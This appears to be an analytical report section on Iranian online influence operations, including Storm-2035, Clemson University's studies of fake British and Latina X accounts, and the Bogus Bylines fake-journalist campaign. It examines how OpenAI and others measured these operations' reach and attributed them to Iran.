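A typical tweet got between 150 and 350 views and no likes, shares or comments. At that rate, a batch of twelve would get between 1,800 and 4,200 views. Fewer people would have seen the tweets, perhaps far fewer, since the same few hundred could have seen all twelve, and some views may have come from the operators checking their own work. A single tweet from the main Sneer Review account typically recorded more views than two Storm-2035 batches combined, though the Sneer Review views may not have been real.

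OpenAI found no case of real users passing the tweets on to a larger audience. It rated the operation Category 1, for activity on one platform with little evidence that real people had picked it up.

That is lower than the low Category 2 ratings of August 2024 and February 2025, but the difference again reflects where the operators posted. In 2024 they used X and Instagram and ran websites, while in the June case OpenAI found their comments only on X.

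The move to a single platform may have been a precaution. OpenAI thought the operators were trying harder to keep their different lines of work apart. Doing so would limit how much any one operator's ChatGPT use could reveal. In 2024 the same set of ChatGPT accounts produced both the articles and the social media comments, which allowed OpenAI to connect the websites with the X accounts for the first time. In the February case, a single user's work exposed a link between two Iranian operations.

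Better security of this kind can also lower an operation's rating. If Storm-2035 had moved its articles to other ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI missed, or to another company's model, OpenAI would have seen only the activity on X and rated the operation on that basis. Its finding that the comments appeared "only" on X applies just to text that these users generated. There is no evidence that Storm-2035 moved its articles in the June case, but OpenAI did not say what had happened to the websites that it and Microsoft had exposed, which covered four languages.

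## What later evidence says about the Iranian accounts and their reach

OpenAI's Category 1 rating covers tweets that the company traced to ChatGPT. Those tweets typically got a few hundred views and no likes. Researchers at Clemson University started instead from suspicious accounts on X, and in 2024 they found Iranian propaganda with a much larger audience.

### Eighty fake Britons and 3.2 million likes

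*What's Hiding Under the Kilt?* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) described more than 80 X accounts that claimed to belong to people in Scotland, England and Northern Ireland. About 90% posed as women, and nearly all the profile pictures seemed to be stolen from real people. The accounts had posted about 250,000 messages since late 2021. They supported Scottish independence, attacked conservative politicians and, once the war in Gaza began, condemned Israel. Together they had nearly 250,000 followers, over a million reposts and over 3.2 million likes. The most popular post had 82,000 likes and more than a million views.

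Linvill and Warren published their study a month after OpenAI first banned Storm-2035. They criticized OpenAI for playing down that operation on the grounds that most of its posts got little response. They wrote that most posts from the network they had studied at Clemson also got little response, but that influence operations "should not be judged by median post engagement". The median is the figure for the middle post when posts are ranked by popularity, so it doesn't show how well the most popular ones did. Posts from the Clemson network averaged about 13 likes even though most got little response, so a popular minority earned most of the likes.

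The objection is sound, and it also applies to the June 2025 report, where OpenAI again gave figures for "typical" tweets. But OpenAI added that it had found no case of real users passing the comments on to larger audiences, and that covers every comment it had identified, including the most popular. OpenAI rated only those comments, so its rating would not cover a viral post written by hand. The network Clemson described started about a year before ChatGPT was available, so OpenAI could not have rated its early posts.

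The network produced a lot of what Linvill and Warren call engagement spam, and its most popular post was an image with a request to retweet if you agreed. Posts about British politics and Scottish independence got likes roughly in proportion to their number. Posts about Gaza got far fewer likes, and in some weeks almost none. The operators had built an audience for Scottish politics that mostly ignored their posts about Gaza, the subject closest to Iran's own interests.

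According to the study, the network wrote or reposted at least 4% of the posts on X about Scottish independence from January to March 2024. That was about 21,000 of just over 520,000 posts containing "Scotland" or "Scottish" along with "independent" or "independence". The true share was probably higher, because the researchers had probably missed some accounts and because 39% of the network's posts in those months included an image, often with few words for a keyword search to match.

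However, this is a share of posts, and operators can post as much as they like. It does not show what share of readers they had. Linvill and Warren also calculated that the network's share of the conversation was four to five times that of the Scottish National Party's official account, but that compares more than 80 accounts with one.

Even with these reservations, the network would probably have rated at least Category 2 on Nimmo's scale, since real people in more than one political community spread its posts. Linvill and Warren believed some Instagram and TikTok accounts belonged to the same campaign. If those accounts also had real audiences, the network could have reached Category 3.

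### How Clemson connected the network to Storm-2035's websites

Clemson's network is connected to Storm-2035 indirectly, through a website called notourwar.com. If the two were the same operation, OpenAI's ratings would look much too low.

Nio Thinker, Savannah Time and EvenPolitics, three of the sites Microsoft had exposed, shared an IP address with Notourwar.com, which also used the same version of WordPress and the same mix of plug-ins. On November 16, 2023, Notourwar.com published an apparently invented story in which American whistleblowers at the Souda Bay naval base in Crete revealed that the US military was helping Israel choose targets in Gaza.

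Three days later the fake British accounts started spreading the story. Thirty-five of them posted about it at least 238 times, using hashtags that nobody outside the network used but not linking to the article. On November 20 the same text appeared on the site of IUVM Press, part of the International Union of Virtual Media. Within another day the story had reached sites that posed as Indonesian, Nigerian and Italian news outlets. Researchers call this narrative laundering, because each new outlet makes it harder to see where a story came from.

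Linvill and Warren also found that the accounts posing as Britons had attacked Israeli athletes with the odd phrase "Olympics with the taste of blood". The phrase had appeared shortly before on a site affiliated with IUVM, and almost nowhere else. In 2020, the US Justice Department had seized IUVM web domains that it said were used by or for the IRGC. Clemson attributed the X network to the IRGC or someone working on its behalf.

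This is good evidence that the accounts and the websites helped with the same campaign, but weaker evidence that the same people ran them. Unrelated customers of a hosting company can share an IP address. The matching plug-ins make a coincidence less likely, but one contractor could have built sites for several teams. In OpenAI's February 2025 case, one user worked for both IUVM and Storm-2035, which would fit a shared team or a shared supplier. Linvill and Warren did not report that any of their 80 accounts were among the dozen OpenAI found on X, so their findings don't establish that the 3.2 million likes went to Storm-2035.

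### Blackouts, location labels and a disputed 26%

In June 2025, during its war with Israel, Iran cut most of its population off from the internet, and some accounts supporting Scottish independence stopped posting. Accounts stopped posting again in January 2026, when Iran imposed another blackout during anti-government protests.

The accounts' silence during the blackout suggests that their operators were in Iran, since someone in Glasgow would have no reason to stop posting when Tehran goes offline. The evidence is stronger if researchers had listed the accounts before the blackout, because a later search for accounts that went quiet will also find real people who were on vacation. Two silences that both match blackouts are much less likely to be a coincidence.

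An account's silence during a blackout doesn't show which organization in Iran ran it, whether it used ChatGPT or whether anyone in Scotland was reading. Accounts that kept posting could still have been run from Iran, since their operators may have scheduled posts in advance or had a connection that the government left open. According to O'Connor, the Belfast accounts from OpenAI's June case posted coordinated praise of Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, during June and July 2025, so they weren't silent throughout either month.

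Cyabra, a company that sells software for detecting fake accounts, estimated that 26% of the profiles it examined in the online discussion of Scottish independence were fake. This is compatible with Clemson's 4%, because Cyabra counted profiles and Clemson counted posts, in different periods. The fake profiles were also not necessarily Iranian. Cyabra has a commercial reason to find a big problem, and outsiders would need its list of profiles to check the number.

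The Scottish National Party objected that claims like this smear real supporters of independence. The concern is fair because, even if Cyabra was right, about three quarters of the profiles belonged to real people, and every mistake in the other quarter would mean a Scottish voter had been labelled a foreign fake.

In November 2025, X began showing each account's apparent location and the kind of app it used to connect. X placed the four Belfast accounts in the Netherlands, which O'Connor attributes to a VPN, but listed them as connecting through Android apps in Iran or "West Asia". X's head of product has called the information 99% accurate, though X warns users that travel and VPNs can affect it.

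A label like this, which anyone can check, is strong evidence against an account's claim to belong to a student in Belfast. It is weaker evidence about who runs the account, because "West Asia" covers many countries and even an Iranian label doesn't show whether the operator is the IRGC, a private company or an individual.

### The Belfast accounts after the ChatGPT ban

O'Connor's study of the Belfast accounts is the closest thing to an outside check on the June 2025 rating, because OpenAI had cited the same accounts. The four accounts posted 5,405 times between August 16, 2024, and February 4, 2026. Their combined average of about ten posts a day is close to the dozen tweets that the operators usually requested from ChatGPT at once.

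Each account had a few hundred followers at most. The most popular post, a picture of a protest in Italy, got 137 replies, reposts and likes across all four accounts. Over almost 18 months, the posts received thousands of interactions, some from journalists, activists and public figures, but averaged roughly one per post.

The accounts added popular but unrelated hashtags to attract readers. More than a third of the posts, including one about the Irish republican hunger striker Bobby Sands, carried the hashtag of *Yalı Çapkını*, a Turkish television drama. Others used hashtags for an Italian model or a Swedish football club. Some of the few hundred views that OpenAI recorded for a typical tweet may therefore have come from fans of the drama rather than people interested in Irish unity.

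Only about a quarter of the posts mentioned Ireland, while roughly half were about Palestine, Israel and Iran. The accounts posted just seven times about Ireland's presidential election in October 2025. One of those posts called the winner, Catherine Connolly, an "MP", though anyone who followed Irish politics would know that members of the lower house are called TDs.

This evidence supports Category 1 as a description of the accounts' reach. OpenAI announced in early June 2025 that it had removed the operators from ChatGPT, but the accounts kept posting on X. On July 14, 45 of their 50 posts followed one template, with the same three hashtags and a complaint about US sanctions on the International Criminal Court. All four accounts were still active in the days before January 3, 2026, when they praised Qasem Soleimani, the IRGC general whom the United States had killed six years earlier.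 By March, X had suspended two of them. The other two had new names and claimed to be Scottish independence activists in Edinburgh.

OpenAI's ban took away a writing tool but left the operators with their X accounts and followers. They could also switch to another company's model. Mina (2026) notes in *Iran's Borrowed Faces* that Anthropic found several Iran-related operations using Claude, though there is no evidence that any of them was Storm-2035. Only X could remove the accounts, and as long as it didn't, the operators could reuse them for a different cause by changing the name and city.

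### Clemson's 2026 network and the turn to war

On March 11, 2026, Murray and Linvill published a study of a newer network in which they counted at least 62 accounts. The Jerusalem Post reported 61, with 47 on X, nine on Instagram and five on Bluesky. Thirteen of the X accounts posed as Latina women in Texas, California, Venezuela and Chile and wrote in Spanish. The rest claimed to be in Scotland, England or Ireland and wrote in English.

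The Spanish-language accounts posted at nearly the same times and in nearly the same amounts. The British and Irish accounts fell into several clusters, which suggests several operators. They could still work on the same subject. On January 4, 2026, the day after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro, O'Connor's supposed Belfast students began using #FreeMaduro and hashtags in Spanish.

Within 24 hours of the US and Israeli attack on Iran on February 28, the accounts were posting Iranian propaganda about the war. Ella Murray told Euronews (2026) that they had "completely pivoted" to footage of Iranian strikes on Israel, Saudi Arabia and other enemies. After Khamenei's death, some praised him as a martyr, and others shared an AI-generated image of a destroyed American base. A supposed Scottish nationalist who starts celebrating Iranian missiles overnight is not very believable, so the operators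 were giving up disguises they had spent months building. According to Clemson, Iran faced a threat to its existence and used every account it had, even those unlikely to reach the American or Israeli public.

Darren Linvill told PolitiFact that such campaigns place accounts in online communities and then "leverage the influence they gain over time" for Iran. If so, a low rating early on may only mean that the accounts are still growing, which is a reason to take small accounts seriously. But this network had little influence to use when the war came. Its X accounts had published 59,403 original posts and received thousands of reposts, or less than one repost per post. The earlier Scottish network had averaged about four. Clemson described the reach as relatively limited, and the "millions of users" potentially reached include everyone who could have seen the posts, whether or not they did.

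Clemson's abstract attributes the network to the IRGC, but neither it nor The Jerusalem Post's account of the study names Storm-2035. O'Connor makes the connection, reporting that Clemson examined the same four Belfast accounts that OpenAI had cited. This overlap links at least part of Clemson's network to the June 2025 case, and it is a much stronger link than the shared hosting of 2024. But O'Connor treats the whole network as Storm-2035 and as affiliated with the IRGC, while OpenAI had said only that the operation was likely linked to Iran.

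Clemson and OpenAI also seem to disagree about whether the operators used AI to write their posts. Clemson found that the posts showed "no sign of being written by a large language model" and contained occasional human errors. OpenAI had matched tweets from the June accounts to ChatGPT's output. Both findings could be correct if the operators wrote their own posts after the ban, or if only some of the accounts ever used ChatGPT. OpenAI's evidence is better for the earlier tweets, because it is hard to tell whether a person wrote a tweet from only a sentence or two of text.

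Including the Instagram and Bluesky accounts would raise the operation to Category 2 under OpenAI's wording but would not add many readers. OpenAI may not have been able to include them in June 2025. According to Fox News' *Iranian regime spreading anti-Israel propaganda across dozens of social media accounts*, most of the network's accounts were less than a year old in March 2026, so some may not have existed when OpenAI investigated. X suspended most of the network's accounts on its platform after Clemson published its study.

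### Bogus Bylines

OpenAI has given its highest rating for an Iranian operation to Bogus Bylines, which it exposed in October 2026 in the same report as Dark Clark. The operators invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, and offered their articles to real publications. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that OpenAI found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, published between July 2025 and October 2026. The number increased after the war began.

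The operators gave ChatGPT a draft in English and asked it to compare the draft with a particular outlet's submission guidelines. They approved the changes it suggested, then had it write an email to the editor. They also created social media profiles for several of the journalists, so that an editor who looked up the name would find something.

The *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida, published a column about the war under the name of Ervin B. Hoskins, one of the invented writers. According to Mina, it arrived through PeaceVoice, an organization that had supplied the paper with articles for years. The publisher found the column thoughtful and trusted PeaceVoice, so he did not check who Hoskins was. PeaceVoice said it had not known Hoskins was invented either, and it later tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions.

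The same operators also wrote large numbers of comments in Persian and English. They aimed more than two dozen series of hostile replies at Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in Britain. These comments did about as badly as Storm-2035's. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that they usually got only a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. In internal reports, the operators measured their success by the number of views on the posts they had commented on, a measure OpenAI called misleading.

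OpenAI rated the articles Category 4 and the comments Category 2. The articles did better because some outlets promoted them on their own social media pages. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, though follower counts don't measure how many people read an article. Category 4 may be slightly too high, since the outlets were small or medium-sized and one of them, Daily Kos, had carried the pieces on a community platform where users can post without the editing that staff writers get.

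The first known article appeared a month after OpenAI's June 2025 report, and the operators, like Storm-2035's, wrote their prompts in Persian. Nothing published about the case supports the conclusion that Storm-2035 gave up on tweets and moved to newspapers. Antoniuk reports that OpenAI did not identify the people or organizations responsible, and none of the coverage by Antoniuk, Iran Journal, Mina or The Straits Times mentions Storm-2035. OpenAI compared the operators' methods with those of companies that run influence campaigns for money, which would make the operation more like High Five.
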